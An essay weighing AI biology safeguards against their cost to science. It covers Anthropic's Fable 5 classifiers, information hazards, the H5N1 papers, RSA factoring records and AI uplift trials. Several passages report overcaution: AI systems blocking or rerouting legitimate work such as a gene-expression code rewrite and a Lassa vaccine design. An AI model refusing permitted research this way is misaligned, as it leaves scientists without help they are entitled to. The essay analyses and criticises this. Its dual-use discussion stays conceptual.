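Research on the select agents grew, with more papers per year, more authors, and new authors joining at a faster rate. But each paper took roughly two to five times as much American research funding as before. Authors also entered and left the field faster than before, which was not true of *Klebsiella* researchers. American scientists wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. One plausible explanation is that the rules discouraged work they did not forbid.

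The rules were probably responsible for only part of the extra cost. The government greatly increased its spending on biodefense in the same years, and a sudden increase in funding tends to produce fewer papers per dollar because some of it goes to new buildings and inexperienced teams. The money may also have hidden some of the damage by keeping the total number of papers rising, and an AI company that restricts a field does not provide extra funding to make up for the loss.

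### The Fable 5 biology restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. The company later said it had blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. This might no longer be enough, it says, because well-resourced malicious actors might seek the model's help with very risky biological research, and because the models had become better at real scientific tasks.

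As evidence of this ability, Anthropic described a test with harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The company had several AI systems predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Its newest models had no special training for the task but did better than systems built for work on proteins. The company warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

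Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier. It estimated that waiting would delay the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority of users who had no interest in biology. It chose to release the model sooner and let biologists bear most of the burden.

Anthropic said its safeguards affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but the rate for biologists could have been much higher. If one session in 50 concerned biology, the company could have rerouted every one of them and still stayed well below 5 percent.

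The classifier also stopped work that was hardly biology at all. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes one case. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates how active different genes are from RNA data. He wanted to rewrite it in another programming language and gave Fable 5 a detailed plan, including instructions for testing. The system flagged the request at once and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro eventually got salmon rewritten, so science did not lose the software in this case. The classifier interrupted other harmless requests from people with no connection to research. Anthropic later said users would see far fewer interruptions when interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology once it had narrowed the classifier.

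Researchers objected loudly. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic scientist: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." According to pharmaphorum, some critics were especially angry that the system would sometimes switch models without telling the user, a plan Anthropic soon dropped. For biology, though, Anthropic had already promised in the launch announcement to tell users about any switch.

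On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew the model entirely because of new US export controls. Patro explains that the company could no longer serve anyone who was not a US citizen and had no practical way to check every user's citizenship. Anthropic had restored access by early July, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026). The restored model still had the biology restrictions.

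### The August revision

Anthropic updated the classifier on August 6. Its staff rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Anthropic had overestimated how much it needed to block, or at least had blocked far more than a better classifier needed to. It corrected this in about two months, compared with the 38 years Congress took to correct its law on food additives.

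Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, Anthropic said biologists and chemists would still be limited to its weaker Opus models.

Anthropic's error figures also leave out some of the harm to honest researchers. The company counts a false positive only when a classifier blocks something outside the area it is meant to cover. A legitimate vaccine project in virology is inside that area, so blocking it counts as correct. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but the classifiers could still be blocking many legitimate virologists.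 For the same categories, Anthropic charges for requests it refuses before the model has written anything, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

### Who has access now

Biologists can now apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program to use several of its models with looser biology safeguards, including Claude Mythos 5.2, the vetted-access version of Fable 5.2. In October, Anthropic still advised on its help page against using the two previous versions of Fable for professional biology research, and said it would send a large fraction of dual-use requests, including drug design, to a weaker model. OpenAI, which also vets institutions, concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

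How much an unverified scientist loses depends on the field. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, so the safeguards reduce performance very little across science in general. But an average can hide a large loss in a few subjects. Claude Opus 5.5, which belongs to the weaker class of models that has usually handled rerouted requests, scored 58.7 percent on the same test. A virologist whose every question went to a model of that kind would be at a considerable disadvantage compared with a physicist whose questions were not rerouted.

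Anthropic's own experiments suggest what such a virologist might be missing. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that the work had produced strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80 percent of the time. These results come from the company that sells the model, and a promising candidate is still far from being a medicine. But Anthropic cannot consistently advertise gains this large and treat the loss from withholding them as small.

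### A vaccine for Lassa fever

Lassa fever is a viral disease that people in West Africa catch mainly from rodents. After a recent resurgence in Nigeria, the federal government asked researchers to develop vaccines. One scientist who responded had a laboratory that makes vaccines using bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The scientist planned to use genetic data from strains circulating in Nigeria to choose which parts of the Lassa virus a vaccine should teach the immune system to recognize.

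The scientist asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek helped much more, and the scientist used its guidance to complete a design that is now ready for laboratory evaluation. In a published account, the scientist supports biological safeguards but asks what the refusals achieved if another system would answer.

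This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how good DeepSeek's advice was. If the advice was sound, the refusals delayed the project only slightly. If ChatGPT or Claude would have found a flaw in the design that DeepSeek missed, the laboratory may spend months testing a vaccine that cannot work, and nobody would think to blame the refusals. The scientist also worries that safety rules will hinder researchers in poorer countries who study local diseases more than others. That seems likely, since their laboratories may have fewer specialists nearby to ask when an AI system declines to help.

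## When is true knowledge dangerous enough to withhold?

The scientist designing a Lassa vaccine lost some help because two companies' systems treated true information as too risky to share. Withholding true information is sometimes clearly right. Scanlon's inventor, for example, should not hand out the nerve gas recipe, even though an honest chemist might learn something from it. But most scientific questions are far less dangerous than that, and it is hard to decide how much danger would justify the loss to science.

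### Information hazards

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. The bombing of Hiroshima, for example, showed physicists everywhere that an atomic bomb would work. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something already public. A person who wants to do harm has many methods to consider, and an expert who publicly warns about one of them shortens the search.

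AI companies can guard against some of these better than others. A company can program a filter to recognize a listed genetic sequence, but an idea may fit into one harmless-looking sentence. Refusing can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. If a model answered questions about every feature of a flu virus except one, the user could infer from its refusal where to look. A broad filter reveals less, so the bluntness that biologists complained about in Fable 5 had at least this advantage.

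The term "information hazard" is easy to overuse because it refers to a risk, so a paper can be one even if it never causes harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group, advises against applying the label to, for example, all biological research, and prefers "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. By that standard, a company that treats a virology question as hazardous should be able to explain, at least roughly, how the answer could lead to an outbreak.

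### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom also offers the most pessimistic view of knowledge in this debate. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

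Bostrom's main example is an alternate history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had also realized that anyone could make a bomb from household materials. He could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, the excluded students would speculate about the reason, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would discover the method anyway. In reality a bomb requires material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

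Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or that world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

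Whether knowledge is dangerous enough to withhold depends on both how easy it is to use and how much destruction it could cause. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilization might last only a few years. This is one reason biology dominates the debate about AI refusals.

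Bostrom's paper gives only limited support for refusals. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because other people will rediscover what a censor hides. But he favors slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which he calls *differential technological development*, and a refusal could contribute to that by buying time. He thinks a general solution would require extremely effective policing and global governance. To illustrate such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that an AI system monitors.

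The economist Robin Hanson objected in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors can do and found none. This is a good reply to the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose black ball would be a sudden break with the past. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet whose air smothers ordinary fires but whose sand is a metal that would burn uncontrollably if anyone learned how to light it. Its inhabitants would have a perfect fire safety record until they understood enough chemistry. Nielsen believed for most of his life that people should pursue basic science openly and aggressively, but now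 doubts that this principle should hold forever. His example, however, could make any field look suspect, since no safety record would count in the field's favor.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* draws the opposite lesson from the urn. It argues that dangerous technologies have antidotes, and that faster and wider research makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. Vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could all counter an engineered virus. One reader replied that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it. I find this convincing for pandemics, since a vaccine maker has much more to do than an attacker. The essay's better argument is that imprecise regulators hold back antidotes along with the dangers. Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 did something like this when it rerouted vaccine research along with everything else.

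Other critics fear the safeguards more than the dangerous knowledge. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that treating human survival as a security problem leads toward global surveillance, and that a global security elite could pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that totalitarian rule radicalizes some of its victims, so a surveillance state might increase the number of people who want to destroy everything. His main example is a character in a novel, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

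These political objections apply much more to world government and monitored collars than to an AI system that declines a question. Ćirković also thinks the urn is a poor model because inventions build on one another, so researchers could map which lines of work lead toward danger before anyone reaches it. If they can do this even roughly, an AI company could restrict a few branches of virology and leave the rest alone.

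### Weighing harm against benefit

Very few questions that people ask an AI system could lead to the end of civilization. For the rest, the usual argument for withholding help is a comparison of expected harm and expected benefit:

(p₁ − p₀) × H > B

Here p₀ is the yearly probability of a catastrophe if the AI system does not help, p₁ is the probability if it does, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and B is the expected yearly benefit of helping, in the same units as H. If the left side is larger, the company should withhold the help.

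Suppose that help with some area of virology would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Multiplying the added chance by 10 million gives 100 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that the same help would speed up medical research enough to save 300 lives a year. On these figures the company should help. But nobody can estimate the added chance very precisely, and if it were ten times higher, the help would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year and the company should refuse.

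| Added probability per year | Expected deaths per year | Expected lives saved per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 300 | Help |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 300 | Help |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | Withhold |

This kind of uncertainty raises the expected number of deaths above the middle estimate. If an analyst thinks the three rows are equally likely, the expected number is the average of 10, 100 and 1,000, which is 370. That is above the threshold of 300, so the analyst should withhold the help, even though two of the three rows favor giving it. Someone who reports only a best guess will tend to understate the danger. The benefit is uncertain too, and a vaccine that stopped a natural pandemic could save far more than 300 people a year. When nobody can defend even a rough range for the probabilities, some people would replace this calculation with a precautionary rule.

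An average can also hide how deaths are spread over time. Here, "a hundred deaths a year" means a very long run of years with no deaths, then one in which 10 million people die, so the average can make the risk seem minor. Anyone who thinks a single catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, because it might also bring down governments or hospitals, should use a larger H.

The formula uses the added risk because the company's decision changes only that part. With AI help, the total risk in the example is 2 in 100,000, or 200 expected deaths a year, but half of those deaths would be expected without it. The difference between total and added risk matters more when the existing danger is large. Suppose the chance of the same pandemic were already 1 in 1,000 a year, and the user wanted a fact that is in every virology textbook. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year,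 but refusing to repeat the fact would save nobody. Researchers have tried to measure how much uplift AI systems give.

If an answer helps defenders more than attackers, giving it makes a catastrophe less likely or less deadly, so withholding it is a mistake even on security grounds.

### When publishing helps defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake text. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually publish it after giving the software's maker time to fix it. They argue that attackers will find the flaw anyway, and that defenders cannot fix a flaw they do not know about. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when those arguments hold in other fields.

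Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. It therefore most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. An AI system that could help apply findings would extend this zone to less skilled people. Publication helps defenders if the knowledge is new to them, a good defense is possible, and they can get that defense to everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

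Knowledge is safer to publish when defenders can use it quickly. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and millions of computers then install the fix automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear weapons are the worst case. A country that learned to enrich uranium in the 1960s became better able to destroy its neighbor's cities but no better able to protect its own, because centrifuge designs don't help anyone build shelters. With viruses, it depends on the finding. Defenders can use one if they can turn it into a vaccine fairly soon, but scientists still have no HIV vaccine after four decades of work.

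Scientists sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think scientists should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This partly conflicts with counting only the risk that each answer adds. If ten AI companies each assume that the other nine will answer a question, each will conclude that its own answer adds no risk, and all ten will answer. A company deciding alone should consider the risk its own answer adds, while an industry body or government writing a rule for everyone should consider the combined risk of all the answers.

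The framework covers only security and leaves out the ordinary benefits of openness, such as new medicines and economic growth, so a finding that helps attackers more than defenders can still be worth publishing.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately showed that altered forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Some experts had doubted that it could spread easily among mammals.

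The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to contain a data hazard. It was too late to contain the idea hazard, since Fouchier had already described his results at a conference and the dispute had made the research front-page news around the world.

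In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board changed its mind and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that his virus was less deadly than early reports suggested, as the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. The board also heard that the details could help people who monitor flu in birds to recognize dangerous changes, and it no longer thought that the papers would immediately enable someone to do harm. Another reason was that officials had not found a workable way to give the full papers only to scientists who needed them. Both papers appeared within months.

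The case is close on Shevlane and Dafoe's test. The people best placed to misuse the details were trained virologists, who are few. The warning that H5N1 might become a pandemic virus was valuable to governments, but they could get it from the conclusions alone. The details mostly helped the specialists who track the virus, and many countries with outbreaks had little capacity to act on what those specialists found. I think the board's first advice would have been the better one if there had been a way to share the details selectively. Verified access to AI models is an attempt to provide the kind of selective sharing that officials lacked in 2012.

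American policy then shifted from restricting papers to restricting experiments. Turning down a proposal is easier than suppressing a result that dozens of people have already read. Restricting experiments also reduces the risk of an accident, which editing a paper does not. In 2012 the government told its agencies to review certain dual-use research before and during funding. In 2014 it stopped funding new gain-of-function studies on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in 2017, once it had a special review process for such studies. A broader policy was about to take effect in May 2025 when President Trump ordered a replacement and had agencies suspend research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function.

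The replacement policy came in July 2026. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the dispute that followed, explains that the government will no longer fund seven kinds of experiment, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. It also will not fund work on "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. The policy appears to cover every pathogen, whereas earlier rules concentrated on a limited set. An independent board will review borderline projects, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. The 2011 ferret experiments would almost certainly not qualify for funding today. The policy does not yet cover privately funded research, because Congress would have to pass a law to do that.

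Even people who wanted stricter rules have doubts about these. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such experiments, told reporters that the policy could be too loose as well as too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports concern that the vague wording will confuse scientists about what the government will support. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports warnings from infectious disease experts that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

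The projects already on hold suggest that the critics have a point. According to Huxiu, 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so research on it is unlikely to add much to the risk of a sudden pandemic. It is also one of the world's deadliest infections, so the research could save many lives. The risks and the benefits both favor letting most of these projects continue.

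### The factoring records

Codebreaking gives a different result. In RSA, a widely used encryption system, each public key includes the product of two large prime numbers, which anyone can see. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. Anyone who recovers them can read messages sent to the key's owner or forge the owner's signature. Longer numbers are harder to factor. Since 1991, researchers have tested their methods on a published list of challenge numbers, which don't protect anything, to find out how long a key needs to be.

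The factoring record was 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines. Weis warned that many organizations with large data centers could now break 1,024-bit keys.

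Both men made their results public, and on Shevlane and Dafoe's account they were right to. An intelligence agency with its own data centers and mathematicians could probably have done the same work in secret, so the announcements gave the most capable attackers little, while giving defenders a clear and timely warning. Defenders also have a good remedy in longer keys, which are readily available. More than a decade ago, the US standards agency told federal agencies to stop relying on 1,024-bit keys. So Anthropic can consistently let an employee announce a codebreaking record while restricting what the public can learn about viruses from its best model.

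Even large numbers of cryptographic keys can be replaced fairly quickly. In 2017 researchers discovered that a widely used chip generated weak RSA keys. They told the manufacturer in February and published their findings in the autumn. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained the chip, and in November the government suspended the affected certificates and let people update their cards over the internet. People cannot be vaccinated remotely. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines extraordinarily fast, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but a year after that only about half of the world's population was fully vaccinated.

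The remedy in codebreaking is incomplete, though. Some old devices have short keys built into their hardware, which their owners may not know about or be able to change. A new key also doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. An attacker who stored traffic protected by a 1,024-bit key ten years ago may soon be able to read it.

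## Does AI make hazardous knowledge easier to use?

Codebreaking happens entirely on computers, where AI agents can do most of the work themselves. Someone planning an attack with a virus also needs a laboratory and the skill to work in one, so how much an AI system helps depends on what that person already has.

### What an attacker lacks

Anyone who wants to make a biological weapon needs five things, and may lack any of them:

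- facts, such as which methods exist;
- the ability to combine those facts into a workable plan;
- hands-on laboratory skill;
- materials and equipment;
- persistence, which includes time, money and the patience to fail repeatedly.

AI systems can probably help more with planning than with finding facts, which textbooks and search engines also supply easily. They could help a novice who has read a hundred papers without knowing which three matter. An expert already knows, and mostly saves time or gets help with a neighboring field. A chatbot can't supply a laboratory or do the physical work, but it can suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph. It also can't make anyone persist, although people are less likely to give up when they seem to be making progress.

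The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, several trained scientists and years to work. In the early 1990s its members tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but as far as anyone knows these attempts killed nobody. They later killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. Since the sect had money and time, its biological program probably lacked a sound plan, the skill to carry it out, or both. Researchers run uplift trials, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous work, to find out whether AI can fill such gaps.

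### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial was run by a research group called Active Site in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves molecular biology. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

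The participants worked on five tasks that together modeled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and making the virus. The only virus they produced was a harmless type used in gene therapy. Staff provided safety training and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and participants had to pick out the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

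Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent. This gap narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

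The finding of "no significant difference" is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes people worse) to 2.62. A very large effect from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

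The trial also covered only some of the steps needed to make a weapon. The organizers supplied the materials and paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, so participants needed much less persistence of their own. Even so, 25 people quit early or missed too many sessions. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and stock it without attracting attention, but could take longer than eight weeks. An attacker could also consult an AI system in the evenings, which the participants were not allowed to do.

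### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Many people read the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on skills no chatbot can teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. But another possible explanation was that the models had given bad advice.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by reviewing the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Their team came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, and the research organization RAND. They concentrated on the DNA task because its first step needs no manual skill. In that step, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them.

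The hands-on work may have been less of an obstacle than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials had ordered the right ones, but only 12 of them succeeded. However, many had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 people were using the wrong pieces and another four were using the wrong method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 percent, about twice what the original figures implied.

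Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes, especially when participants worded their questions badly, and that 2026 models no longer make several of them. If so, a new trial would probably find more uplift. The 41 percent may somewhat overstate how much a workable plan helps, though, because people who got one from an unreliable model may also have been more careful at the bench. Hands-on skill was a real barrier in this trial, since 17 of the 29 still failed, but it was a lower barrier than the headline result suggested.

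Trials like this take a long time to organize. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says this one took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Both models are now long out of date.

### Trials on paper

Trials done entirely on a computer are faster, and their results look more dramatic. Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions about dual-use biology and found that those with AI help were about four times as accurate as those without. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose only from 5 percent to 17 percent. The novices with AI also did worse than the AI models did alone, perhaps because they ignored good answers or asked poor questions.

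A large relative increase in a novice's chance of success may mean little for one attacker but still matter if thousands of people try. Suppose a project has five steps, and AI raises a novice's chance of getting each one right from 5 to 17 percent. The chance of getting all five right then rises more than 400-fold, from about 1 in 3 million to about 1 in 7,000, but the novice will still almost certainly fail. This example is too simple, because real people can repeat a failed step.

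Experts may benefit more than novices, although the evidence is mixed. In a 2024 trial, OpenAI found that access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of plans by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a trial of 33 biologists with doctorates that Anthropic reported in 2026, those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Nobody produced a plan that the graders considered fully workable. But when the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked trained biologists in 2025 to predict the consequences of creating mirror bacteria, a subject new to them, the group with AI did slightly worse, partly because invented facts in the models' answers misled them.

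All three trials measured what people could write down. No public laboratory trial seems to have tested AI help for experienced scientists, or even for people with a year or two of training. This is a serious gap, because such people are better able to use good advice than complete beginners are.

AI models have outscored experts for some time on tests the models take by themselves. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61 percent on a set of difficult virology questions on which experts score about 22 percent. But the models in the 2025 trial had also outscored experts on biology tests, and the novices who used them were no more likely to finish. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) explains one reason for such gaps. Finding an error planted in a published protocol is a different task from working out why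 a user's own experiment failed, so a high score on the first is only indirect evidence of ability at the second.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks have also become too easy to measure what newer models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think are most relevant to real danger. The average scores therefore deserve less weight, but the gains on difficult tasks are not reassuring.

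### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people find hard to write down and usually acquire through practice. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly with supervision from someone experienced. Even a good written protocol needs adjusting to the local water, equipment and chemicals. On this view, a novice who could ask an AI system about every protocol ever published would still be far from able to make a weapon.

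Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes or keeping samples sterile, in days with supervision and in weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills, which thousands of students, including high-schoolers, learn every year.

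The 2025 trial partly supports both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because it depends on sterile technique and on recognizing healthy cells by eye. More than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, which supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Yet hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, even with pay and a stocked laboratory. The students Jia and colleagues mention also have teachers and teammates, whereas someone working in secret has to notice every mistake alone. It is difficult to settle in public whether the simplest path really needs so little skill, since a detailed answer would itself be an information hazard.

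Expert judgment is harder to teach than manual technique, but it may be easier for AI to supply, because it consists of decisions rather than movements. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that scientists overestimate how hard it would be to put their knowledge into a form others can use. If that is right, much of what now counts as tacit knowledge could end up in AI training data.

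AI has not yet made hazardous knowledge easier to use, at least where that requires judging which experiment to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and each met only about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Adding a one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. An experienced scientist could often provide such a hint, but a novice would not know what to say. So at present, AI probably helps people who already have some judgment more than it helps novices.

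### The 2022 experiment with toxic molecules

An earlier, much-cited chemistry experiment involved designing molecules but no laboratory work. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues described repurposing an AI model at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company. The model normally proposed molecules for possible medicines and avoided toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on how new technologies might affect weapons, they had it look for toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria. These included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

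The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules. The toxicity figures were predictions, and some of the new molecules might have been unstable or impossible to produce. An attacker needs five things, and the model supplied only part of one of them, the plan. People who want a lethal chemical can already find the names of several in a history book. They struggle to obtain controlled ingredients and to make the substance without poisoning themselves. The more serious worry was that a new molecule might not appear on any list of controlled chemicals, which would give a capable chemist a way around the law.

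The concern has since extended to proteins. Microsoft describes a 2025 project in which its researchers and outside partners showed that AI could help design candidate toxic proteins that existing safety screening would miss. They then helped strengthen the screening, as computer security experts would.

AI is also changing who can use such tools. In 2022, running a molecule generator required a specialist in computational chemistry. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether a general-purpose coding agent can recreate a specialized biological model from limited published information. When SecureBio ran this test on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, the model scored between 78 and 107 percent on the different tasks and in some cases did better than the published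 tool. Someone with no training in the field may therefore soon be able to obtain a design tool that once required a team to build, though they would still have to make whatever it designed.

### What developers say about their newest models

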